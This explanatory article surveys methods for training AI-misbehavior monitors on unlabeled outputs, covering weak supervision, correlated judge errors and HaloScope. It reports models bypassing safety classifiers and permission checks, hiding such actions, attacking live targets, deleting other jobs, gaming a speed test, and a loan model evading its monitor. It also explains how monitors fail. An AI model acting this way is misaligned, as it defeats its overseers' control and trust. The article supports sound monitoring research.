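# Training monitors for AI misbehavior on a model's own unlabeled outputs

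## The problem: many outputs, few labels

In AI safety, a monitor is a classifier that flags possible misbehavior by a language model, such as deleting files without permission, faking a test result, or misleading the user about either. It reads what the model writes or does, or the numbers the model computes internally. Companies that run large models already use monitors because nobody could read everything those models produce.

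Training a classifier normally requires examples with gold labels, which are trusted marks of whether each example is bad or fine. Deployment traffic, meaning the prompts, outputs and actions from a model's real use, arrives in enormous quantity and almost entirely without gold labels. Researchers have therefore tried several ways of training the monitor on unlabeled traffic, using some regularity in the data in place of the missing labels. This is attractive because the data cost almost nothing. The worry is that the monitor has to learn to detect misbehavior without labels showing what misbehavior is.

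### Why labels are scarce

Misbehavior is rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists cases, caught by internal monitoring, in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses). For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported in an April 2026 risk report that dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, appeared in fewer than one in 500,000 completions (0.0002%). OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (full records of an agent's steps). According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system,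 and no real conversation reached the highest level. All of these figures include only what monitors caught, so the true rates may be higher.

Prevalence, the share of examples that are misbehavior, depends heavily on where the examples come from. The security blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. Ten of the runs, about 8%, ended in autonomous action against real targets on the live internet. A monitor's designer can therefore find misbehavior by looking in unusual settings, but those examples may not represent misbehavior elsewhere.

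Reviewers' time is also limited. At Anthropic, specialist researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories a week, chosen by automated filters as the most suspicious. If they read 50 random completions a week instead, at a prevalence of 0.01% they would find about one bad example every four years on average. Some kinds of misbehavior need more than one reader. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) included cases of specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how a task is scored, in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test set for monitors. They accepted a case only if two independent experts judged it to be gaming rather than incompetence.

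Nor can anyone write down all the kinds beforehand. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 model, which computed an answer in advance and stored it so that its program would look very fast. A reviewer who had seen that trick could label the next instance, but the particular loopholes that a model will find are, as they note, hard to anticipate. (Grouping similar actions and reading a few from each group is one way to discover new tricks.)

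Other outputs exceed the reviewer's skill. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, as quoted in the LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, says that more capable models with complex tools often choose methods the average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. Sometimes even a skilled reviewer cannot tell which label is right. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the label "deceptive" is a claim about what a model believed and wanted, which a transcript may not settle. A model may make a false statement to mislead, to play the part its prompt seemed to ask for, or because the prompt changed what it takes to be true. Intent was also unclear when an unmonitored agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its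 own, but ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

### How developers build monitors today

A method for training monitors without labels has to outperform the monitors developers already use. Most monitors of AI agents are general-purpose language models that a developer prompts with a transcript and instructions about what to look for. Martin and Roger (2026) point out in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that this approach needs no specialized training data.

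Anthropic monitors its internal traffic this way. In the April version, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 1% of the traffic they reviewed. For the monitor that received prompts as well as completions, a second stage discarded 95% of the flags before researchers looked at any. By August, according to ai.rud.is, that monitor covered 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other programmatic traffic that showed signs of tool use, and the hacking incidents described above all occurred in this second category.

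Anthropic mostly had to test these monitors on manufactured misbehavior, using models trained to misbehave, staged attacks, and synthetic transcripts. When it reasoned before answering, the monitor that saw both prompts and completions flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behavior. It caught roughly none of the attacks that used the best strategy devised by a tester from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The prompted monitor is therefore a serious alternative, but its known successes are mostly on examples that people made up.

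The other approach is to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of examples, here labeled transcripts. Because real labels are scarce, the examples are often synthetic. Martin and Roger trained a classifier on 50,000 generated conversations, labeled for whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. They then tested it on a different question, whether an AI agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody requested. The classifier improved 75% as much as it would have if trained directly on the second question.

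Yang and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they fine-tuned a small open model on 153,581 examples of misbehavior and benign conduct. The model became better at catching plain safety violations but worse at catching specification gaming, where it missed 70% of cases, up from 49% before training. The two results are compatible if training helps a model catch misbehavior similar to its training examples but not much else. In that case, training may do little to help catch kinds of misbehavior that nobody has yet seen.

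A probe is the cheap option. While a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into long vectors of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version. If $x_j$ is the activation vector for token $j$ at some middle layer, and the text has $n$ tokens, the score is

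$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the vector. A standard function squeezes $f$, plus a constant, into the range from 0 to 1, and the probe flags the text if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. Training adjusts $w$ so that examples with the label 1 score high and examples with the label 0 score low. The monitored model computes its activations in any case, so the running cost is tiny.

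Google has deployed such probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, which are misuse by the user rather than misbehavior by the model. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes did about as well as prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and a language model for the uncertain 8% gave a lower measured error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. Probes are also fragile. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

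The usual metric for monitors is AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random bad example above a random good one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. Martin and Roger report that training on cyberattack conversations raised a model's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94, which means it ordered 94 of every 100 pairs correctly, up from 84.

### Replacing the labels

The label-free proposal keeps most of this process but gets the labels from a different source. Researchers collect deployment traffic and extract a signal from it. The signal might be agreement among several rough rules, a direction in the model's activations, the logical consistency of its answers, a cluster of similar outputs, or the model's own judgment when prompted. They convert the signal into pseudo-labels, which are guesses that training treats as true. They train a monitor on the pseudo-labels, deploy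 it, and collect more traffic. The cycle can then repeat, with the monitor's own classifications as one of the sources.

Training a monitor on guesses can be better than using the guesses directly. One reason is that the signal may be slow to compute, while a trained monitor can be fast. The more important reason is that training can average out mistakes. If the pseudo-labels are wrong on a random tenth of the examples, no simple pattern predicts the errors, and a classifier with enough data can end up more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learned from. But if the pseudo-labels are wrong on every output that contains, say, Portuguese, the monitor learns that error too. A second round of pseudo-labeling and training can reduce random errors further, but it can also entrench systematic ones. Telling the two cases apart requires gold labels from outside this process, which take effort to collect.

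So far, only the monitor is trained. In a more ambitious version, the developer also uses the monitor's verdicts to train the monitored model, giving it less reward whenever the monitor flags an output. Smith and colleagues mention this as one use for a working deception detector. A miss then does more than let one bad output through, because the model earns full reward for that output and becomes more likely to repeat the behavior.

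Smith and colleagues discuss one such case, in which other researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. The researchers deliberately biased the rewards towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality in the model's written summaries. The trained model evaded the monitor by describing applicants from disfavored backgrounds more critically. It need not have planned to deceive anyone, since training rewarded whatever the monitor missed. Developers know of this danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes adding a monitoring classifier, modified to avoid encouraging evasion, to the company's reinforcement-learning environments, where models learn from reward. The danger is worse with a label-free monitor, because the model that adapts to the monitor's mistakes also produces the outputs for the monitor's next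 round of training.

### Prevalence and orientation

Suppose 50 of 10,000 outputs are bad. This prevalence of 0.5% is high compared with Anthropic's figures; at 0.01%, only one output would be bad. Now suppose a method without labels sorts the outputs into two groups of 5,000. Even if all 50 bad outputs land in the same group, the other 4,950 outputs in that group are fine, so the method must have split the outputs by some property other than misbehavior, perhaps topic, length, or whether the output contains code. An unrecorded property of this kind is a latent factor, and its salience is how strongly it stands out in the model's activations or predictions.

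Methods that look for the largest difference in the data tend to find such even splits, because a property's contribution to the variance depends on how many outputs have it. Suppose a yes-or-no property shifts the activations by a distance $d$ along some direction, and a share $p$ of the outputs has it. The property then contributes $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance along that direction. This is $0.25d^2$ for a property that half the outputs have, and about $0.005d^2$, a fiftieth as much, for one that 50 in 10,000 have. Misbehavior that rare would have to shift the activations about seven times as far as an evenly split property, such as the presence of code, to contribute as much variance.

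Low prevalence also makes the usual metrics misleading. A monitor that flags nothing is 99.5% accurate on this batch. Suppose another monitor catches 80% of bad outputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. On a test set with 5,000 of each, it produces 4,000 correct flags and 50 false ones. On the batch with 50 bad outputs, it produces 40 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so most of the outputs it sends to reviewers are harmless. The AUROC is the same in both cases. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger therefore use a variant that counts only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the low end. Many experiments on label-free methods use roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, and a good AUROC on such data is weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect rare misbehavior.

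Misbehavior is rare, so the shortage is of bad examples. Labeling any piece of ordinary traffic "fine" is almost always correct, and Kramár and colleagues included anonymized user traffic among their benign examples.

Suppose the method works perfectly, putting the 50 bad outputs in one group and the other 9,950 in another. The split doesn't show which group is bad, and deciding this is called the problem of orientation. A wrong choice turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. One can guess that the smaller group is the bad one because misbehavior is rare, but the method could also separate out 50 outputs because they are in Portuguese. If half the statements in a dataset are false, group size doesn't help.

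This obstacle is much easier to remove than the other. If a split matches the true labels on 90% of a balanced dataset, five gold labels drawn at random are enough to identify the right orientation about 99% of the time. But if the method has split the outputs by topic rather than by misbehavior, neither orientation is right.

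## Snorkel and its forerunners: combining unreliable rules

One way to replace missing labels is to collect several unreliable opinions about each example and study who agrees with whom. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed this idea for patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody may ever learn the true answer. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without it.

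The procedure starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority opinion on each patient, and then alternates two steps. The first step counts how often each observer disagrees with the current guess. It keeps a separate count for each possible true answer, since an observer may often miss a disease but rarely report one that is absent. The second step recomputes the probability of each answer for each patient, giving more weight to observers with low error rates. On a yes-or-no question, an observer who is right 95% of the time gets about seven times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. The steps repeat until the estimates settle, and Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure".

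### Rules in place of annotators

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) replaced the human observers with short programs called labeling functions. Each one votes +1 or −1 on an example, or abstains. It is a weak source, meaning its votes are better than chance but often wrong. In a monitor for coding agents, one rule might vote "bad" when the agent deletes a file the user never mentioned, and another when the agent edits a test and then reports that all tests pass.

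In the simplest version, rule $i$ votes with probability $\beta_i$ and, when it votes, is right with probability $\alpha_i$. The software searches for the values of $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ that make the observed votes most probable. It then gives each output a probability instead of a hard label, and a classifier trains on those probabilities. An output with probability 0.85 of being bad counts as 85% of a bad example and 15% of a good one.

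Ratner and colleagues tested this on extracting facts from text, such as which genes cause which diseases. Their baseline applied the same rules in a fixed order and took the first vote. Learning the rules' accuracies raised the F1 score by 2.34 points on average. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found. The gain was modest, but developers had often spent weeks or more tuning the baseline.

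A year later, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a complete software system. In a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing rules than by labeling data by hand, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% better than that of models trained on seven hours of hand labeling. On four open-source datasets, the classifiers came within 3.6% on average of ones trained on large hand-labeled datasets. Users still had a small labeled development set to consult while writing rules, and a separate labeled test set.

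The trained classifier can also correctly label examples on which every rule abstains. One sentence in a medical dataset described muscle weakness after a patient received magnesium. All 33 rules abstained on it, but a neural network trained on the rules' labels correctly recognized a chemical causing a disease. The 2016 paper's theorems show that error falls as fast with more unlabeled data as it would with more labeled data, but they don't explain this success. They assume that the text carries no further information about the label once the rules' votes are known, which would mean that no network could distinguish this sentence from any other on which every rule abstains.

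Estimating the rules' accuracies also sometimes helps very little. In the Snorkel experiments, it improved on a plain majority vote by 7.0 percentage points for radiology reports but by only 0.1 for a chemistry dataset. When few examples receive conflicting votes, weighting the rules by estimated accuracy rarely changes the outcome. The same is probably true of rules for unusual agent behavior, which would abstain on most deployment traffic. None of these applications involved misbehavior by a model.

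### Three sources are enough

How can disagreements alone reveal who is accurate? Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, gave an answer that needs no repeated guessing. Let $Y$ be the unknown truth, +1 or −1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the vote of source $i$. The product $\lambda_i Y$ is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is therefore

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i Y] = 2 \times \text{accuracy}_i - 1.$$

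Nobody can compute $a_i$ directly without knowing $Y$. But anyone can compute $E_{ij}$, the average product of two sources' votes, which is the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Because $Y^2 = 1$,

$$E_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i \lambda_j] = \mathbb{E}[(\lambda_i Y)(\lambda_j Y)] = a_i a_j.$$

The last step needs two assumptions. The sources must err independently given the truth, and each must be equally accurate on both classes. With three sources, multiplying $E_{12}$ by $E_{13}$ gives $a_1^2 a_2 a_3$, and dividing by $E_{23}$ removes $a_2 a_3$. So

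$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}E_{13}}{E_{23}}}.$$

Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the values of $a$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The observable products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$ for source 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9, and it recovers the other two in the same way.

The square root does not determine the sign, because every product would be the same if all three sources were wrong as often as they are now right. This is the orientation problem again, and Fu and colleagues solve it by assuming that the sources are better than random on average. In *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2010) solve a similar problem by assuming that we know which class is more common, as we do for misbehavior.

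Independence is a much bigger assumption. Suppose sources 2 and 3 keep their accuracies but make many of the same mistakes, so that both are wrong on 15% of examples instead of 6%. Then $E_{23}$ rises from 0.24 to 0.60, and the estimates change as follows.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
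| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The formula now gives source 1, the most accurate source, the lowest estimated accuracy. The extra agreement between sources 2 and 3 raises the estimates for both, and source 1's estimate falls because it disagrees with them. Source 2 gets so much weight that the combined vote always follows it. The resulting pseudo-labels are 80% accurate, although source 1 alone would have given 90%. The mistake can't be detected from the votes, because three unknown accuracies can fit three products exactly.

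The Snorkel paper gives a more extreme example. Five rules are right 99% of the time and err independently, while another five choose labels at random but always agree with each other. A model that assumes all ten rules are independent estimates the random rules' accuracy at 100% and the good rules' at 50%.

### Language models as the sources

Recent work replaces handwritten rules with language models. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built Weaver, a system that combines 33 models. Some are prompted to judge whether an answer is correct, and others are reward models, which are trained to score responses. For each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems, Weaver had to choose one of 100 answers written by Llama 3.3 70B.

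Weaver first puts all scores on a common scale, turns them into yes-or-no votes and discards verifiers whose votes are too often yes or too often no. It then estimates the remaining verifiers' accuracies from how often pairs of them agree, using a version of the calculation above that allows each verifier's accuracy to differ between correct and incorrect answers. Finally, it selects the answer with the highest estimated probability of being correct.

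Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer and 72.2% for taking the most common one. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%. The gain over taking the most common answer exaggerates the benefit of learned weights, because that method uses no verifiers. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Weaver beat an unweighted average of the same verifiers' scores by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the dataset and the set of verifiers.

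A small model trained on Weaver's pseudo-labels kept about 98% of the full system's performance while using 0.03% of the computation for verification. A developer could similarly use the combined labels of several slow judges to train a monitor that takes little computation to run.

Weaver's good results depend on a small number of gold labels. It uses them to set the thresholds that turn scores into votes and to estimate the share of answers that are correct. Average performance was 79.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold with labels for 1% of the questions raised it to 84.5%, and labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%. More labels brought no further improvement. The researchers had already used labeled training sets to exclude reward models that ranked answers no better than chance.

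The results apply only partly to detecting misbehavior. Between 43% and 83% of Llama's answers were correct, depending on the dataset, and choosing one good answer from 100 is easier than judging every answer separately. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver had trouble finding correct answers on a set of competition problems where they were scarce.

### Do language-model judges err independently?

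Weaver's calculation assumes that verifiers' scores are independent given the truth. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between two verifiers' scores, and take this as a sign of diversity. This is weak evidence, because scores that are mostly noise are also uncorrelated. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that adding verifiers brings diminishing returns because verifiers share biases on hard examples.

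Direct measurements of errors are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so better judges may not solve the problem.

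When a monitor votes only "bad" or "fine", however, two wrong votes on the same output are always identical, so the key question is whether two judges are wrong on the same outputs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer.

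Kohli recorded where each judge erred and computed the correlation between each pair of error records. The average, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the $k$ actual ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Adding more judges of the same kind could never make the panel equivalent to more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

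The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was 72.0% accurate, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been about 94% accurate. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A developer who treats unanimous verdicts as safe pseudo-labels would therefore train on many more errors than they would expect from assuming independence.

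Dawid and Skene's method did not help here. It scored 70.7%, slightly below the plain majority vote, though it gained 0.8 points on another of the four datasets. The result probably differs from Weaver's because Weaver's verifiers varied greatly in quality, with an average gap of about 29 points between the best and the worst, so identifying the bad ones helped. Kohli's judges all had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%.

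The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on the examples where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so ambiguous sentence pairs probably don't fully explain why the judges made the same errors. On the many pairs that were ambiguous, the judges may have shared a reasonable reading that most annotators rejected. A shared reading would also be a problem for a monitor, because if every judge defines "unauthorized" more narrowly than the developer does, their agreement will make the narrow definition look correct.

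Using a different kind of model may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with models built to grade against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors, even when they used more computation to reason.

### Rare misbehavior makes shared errors worse

Suppose two rules each catch 80% of the 50 bad outputs in the earlier batch of 10,000 and raise a false alarm on 1% of the others. If they err independently, they will agree in flagging about 32 bad outputs and only one harmless output. An output flagged by both would then almost certainly be bad, even though each rule is mediocre on its own.

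Suppose instead that 50 harmless outputs set off both rules, perhaps because the agent was deleting its own temporary files. Each rule can still have a 1% false-alarm rate, since that allows about 100 false alarms. But fewer than half of the outputs that both rules flag are now bad. At a prevalence of 0.01%, which is closer to what Anthropic has reported, the batch would contain one bad output, and even ten shared false alarms would outnumber it. So shared errors that hardly matter on a balanced benchmark can make most of the positive pseudo-labels wrong when misbehavior is rare.

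The three-source formula also fails in this setting because it assumes that rules are equally accurate on good and bad outputs, whereas these are 99% accurate on good outputs and 80% accurate on bad ones. Weaver's version drops that assumption but requires the prevalence of bad outputs, which is hard to estimate when random samples contain so few of them.

### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to model the dependence between sources. The 2016 version of data programming let users declare which rules were related, while Snorkel looks for related pairs in the rules' votes. Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 rules, many of them redundant, from all participants in their user study and got an F1 score of 56.6, against 50.0 for the best participant's rules alone.

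Votes can reveal dependence only if there are more than three sources. The example above can be extended with a fourth source that has an accuracy of 0.75 and independent errors. If all four sources erred independently, $E_{12}E_{34}$, $E_{13}E_{24}$ and $E_{14}E_{23}$ would all equal 0.096. The shared errors of sources 2 and 3 raise the last product to 0.24, which shows that the sources do not all err independently. But the votes would look the same if sources 1 and 4 shared errors instead, and when both classes are equally common, no amount of unlabeled data can show which pair does. With more sources, one can choose the explanation that needs the fewest pairs with shared errors.

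That choice assumes that most pairs are independent. The assumption may be reasonable for handwritten rules, but in Kohli's panel the errors of every pair of judges were positively correlated, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.60. If all the judges respond to the same superficial sign of misbehavior, the calculation will treat that sign as the truth and measure each judge's accuracy against it.

A second remedy is to choose sources that rely on different evidence, such as a log of changed files, a probe on the model's activations, and a judge that reads the transcript. This assumes that different evidence leads to different mistakes. Using judges from different model families is a poor substitute. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent judges to 1.9.

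*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids assuming independence but reaches a weaker conclusion. It describes how to find every set of accuracies logically consistent with the votes, including those with shared errors. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 outputs, at least one of them is wrong on 15 or more. This method can prove that a judge is unreliable but never that one is reliable, because two judges who always agree may always be wrong together.

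Gold labels are the surest check on estimated accuracies. On 100 randomly chosen examples, source 1 would get about 90 right, give or take 3, which is enough to reject the false estimate of 0.75. This assumes that the labels are correct and that the examples resemble the traffic the monitor will see. Labels can also show which judge is most accurate. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was 84.2% accurate and the panel 77.7%. But labels cannot make the judges' errors independent, and weighting the judges by their accuracy on gold labels improved on the majority vote by at most 0.2 points.

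Developers must separately choose which outputs to label. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) proposes a system that learns, for each response, which weak verifier to use and when to request a trusted answer. Some selection of this kind is unavoidable when misbehavior is rare. Reviewing the outputs that the rules flag quickly exposes shared false alarms, but it doesn't reveal the bad outputs that every rule misses.

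## HaloScope: finding false answers from the main directions of variation

Combining votes requires several sources for every output. Another approach is to examine the activations of the model that wrote the output, since they may differ when an answer is false. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses this approach to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. It finds the directions along which the activations vary most, treats answers that lie far out along those directions as probably false, and trains a classifier on these pseudo-labels.

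Detecting false answers is different from detecting misbehavior. A model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the right one, and it can delete a user's files without saying anything untrue. HaloScope is still useful evidence about monitors for misbehavior, because it tests whether the property we want to detect is among the largest differences in a model's activations.

### From activations to pseudo-labels

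Du and colleagues describe a model's unlabeled answers as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{unlabeled}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{true}} + \pi\,P_{\text{hal}}$$

Each answer is a hallucination with probability $\pi$ and true otherwise, so $\pi$ is the prevalence of false answers. Its value is unknown, but the researchers expect it to be fairly small in practice.

The method runs each question and its answer through the model and records the activation vector $f_i$ at the last token, usually in a middle layer. It then subtracts the average vector $\mu$ from each one, so the centered $f_i$ describes how answer $i$ differs from the average answer.

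Next, the method stacks the $N$ centered vectors into a matrix $F$, with one row per answer, and applies a standard operation called singular value decomposition:

$$F = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, in order of how much the answers vary along them. The numbers in $\Sigma$, called singular values and written $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, measure the amount of variation along each direction. $U$ records where each answer falls. The first direction is the one that solves

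$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \langle f_i, v\rangle^2.$$

Here $\langle f_i, v\rangle$ is the position of answer $i$ along the direction $v$, measured from the average answer. So $v_1$ is the direction along which the squared distances from the average have the largest sum.

The simplest version of the score is $\zeta_i = \langle f_i, v_1\rangle^2$. Squaring removes the sign, so an answer scores high if it lies far from the average on either side. The full version uses the first $k$ directions:

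$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,\langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2$$

This is an average of the squared distances along the $k$ directions, with more weight on directions along which the answers vary more.

Answers that score above a threshold $T$ get the pseudo-label "false", and the rest get "true". HaloScope thus handles orientation by assuming that the unusual answers are false. It then trains a small two-layer neural network on the pseudo-labels. The network takes the whole activation vector as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each new answer, with higher numbers for answers more likely to be true. The researchers used 100 labeled examples to choose $k$, $T$ and the layer that supplies the activations, so the method is not entirely label-free.

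### How common do false answers have to be?

If a share $p$ of the answers are false, and falsehood shifts the activations by a distance $d$, this shift adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance. After centering, the false answers lie at $(1-p)d$ and the true ones at $-pd$.

Now suppose 10% of the answers are false, with $d = 3$. Half the answers are about medicine and half are about law, with a distance of 2 between the topics in a perpendicular direction. Assume that topic is unrelated to truth and that nothing else varies. Falsehood then adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 9 = 0.81$ to the variance, while topic adds $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 1.0$. The first direction of variation therefore separates the topics, even though falsehood shifts an answer further. Every answer lies at a distance of 1 from the average along this direction, so they all get the same score.

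The first direction separates true answers from false ones only when $9p(1-p)$ exceeds 1, which requires more than about 12.7% of the answers to be false. But if false answers become too common, they stop being unusual. This table gives the squared score along the first direction.

| Share of false answers | First direction | Score of a false answer | Score of a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | topic | 1.00 | 1.00 |
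| 20% | falsehood | 5.76 | 0.36 |
| 40% | falsehood | 3.24 | 1.44 |
| 50% | falsehood | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 70% | falsehood | 0.81 | 4.41 |

When 50% of the answers are false, the method finds exactly the right direction, but the squared score no longer separates true from false. At 70%, it gets the labels backwards. Rates this high do occur, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of one model's responses on a task of turning structured data into text.

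Using more than one direction can help when few answers are false. With $k = 2$ and 10% of answers false, falsehood is the second direction, and false answers score about 3.8 while true ones score 0.5 (up to a common factor). The even topic split doesn't change this gap because it adds the same amount to every score. With an uneven split, true answers can score higher than false ones. If the two topics are replaced by a 10% minority of answers in Portuguese, at a distance of 4 from the rest, true answers in Portuguese score 7.8 and false answers in other languages score only 3.4. A few extreme outliers, including ones inserted on purpose, can dominate a direction in the same way.

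The prevalence of misbehavior is far lower than any in the table. At 0.01%, misbehavior would have to shift the activations by a distance of 100, fifty times the distance between the topics, to add as much variance as the topic split. The few bad outputs would stand out very clearly along the right direction, but that direction is difficult to find.

### The results in 2024

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four sets of questions. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, TriviaQA's are trivia, and those in CoQA and TyDiQA-GP are about a given passage. They used two sizes each of LLaMA-2-chat and OPT, which were already old by 2024 and are far behind today's models. They kept a quarter of the questions for testing and, apart from the 100 validation examples, used the rest as unlabeled traffic. To score the detectors, they counted an answer as true if its BLEURT score, an automatic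 measure of its similarity to a reference answer, was above 0.5.

The rival methods also worked without labels on each answer. Some measured how improbable the answer was under the model (perplexity), or how much the meaning varied across ten answers to the same question (semantic entropy). Others prompted the model for its confidence. The strongest rival on TruthfulQA was a version of contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Papers on hallucination usually multiply AUROC by 100, so a score of 50 is equivalent to random guessing.

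| Dataset | HaloScope, LLaMA-2 7B | Best rival, LLaMA-2 7B | HaloScope, OPT 6.7B | Best rival, OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78.6 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 63.9 |
| TriviaQA | 77.4 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 71.5 |
| CoQA | 76.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 94.0 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 75.3 |

HaloScope beat the best rival on every dataset with both models, although its lead on TriviaQA was tiny. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2 7B, it scored 78.64, close to the 81.04 reached by a classifier trained on gold labels for the same answers.

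The 2.4-point gap is too small to interpret. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the test set had about 200, and an AUROC near 80 on that many examples has a standard error of at least three points. HaloScope's own score varied about as much with minor changes in the data. It was 75.5 with 500 unlabeled answers, 78.6 with 512, and 76.4 with a different random split. The supervised classifier was also trained on only 512 examples, so its score is a low estimate of what supervision can achieve. Still, the result shows that, on this dataset, pseudo-labels from the main directions of variation were nearly as useful as a few hundred gold labels.

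Ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, show that the choice of layer matters a lot. Middle layers, roughly the 8th to the 14th, worked best, and adding up the scores from all layers reduced the AUROC on TruthfulQA to 65.8. Using a moderate number of directions worked better than using one. Weighting the directions by their singular values added only 1.4 points.

Training the classifier also did better on all four datasets than using the score $\zeta$ directly. To see how much of HaloScope's lead came from this step, the researchers trained the same classifier on pseudo-labels from other methods. On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy improved from 62.2 to 66.0 and contrast-consistent search from 68.0 to 69.1. Training therefore removed some errors, but most of HaloScope's advantage came from its pseudo-labels.

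HaloScope's transfer test checks only whether the directions carry over to a new dataset. Du and colleagues used the directions from TriviaQA to pseudo-label TruthfulQA answers, then trained a new classifier on those answers. The AUROC was 76.3, close to the original 78.6. This doesn't show whether a classifier trained on one month's traffic would work on the next month's, which a developer using it as a monitor would need to know. Du and colleagues list large differences between the unlabeled data and the test data as a limitation.

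### Later detectors that use unlabeled outputs

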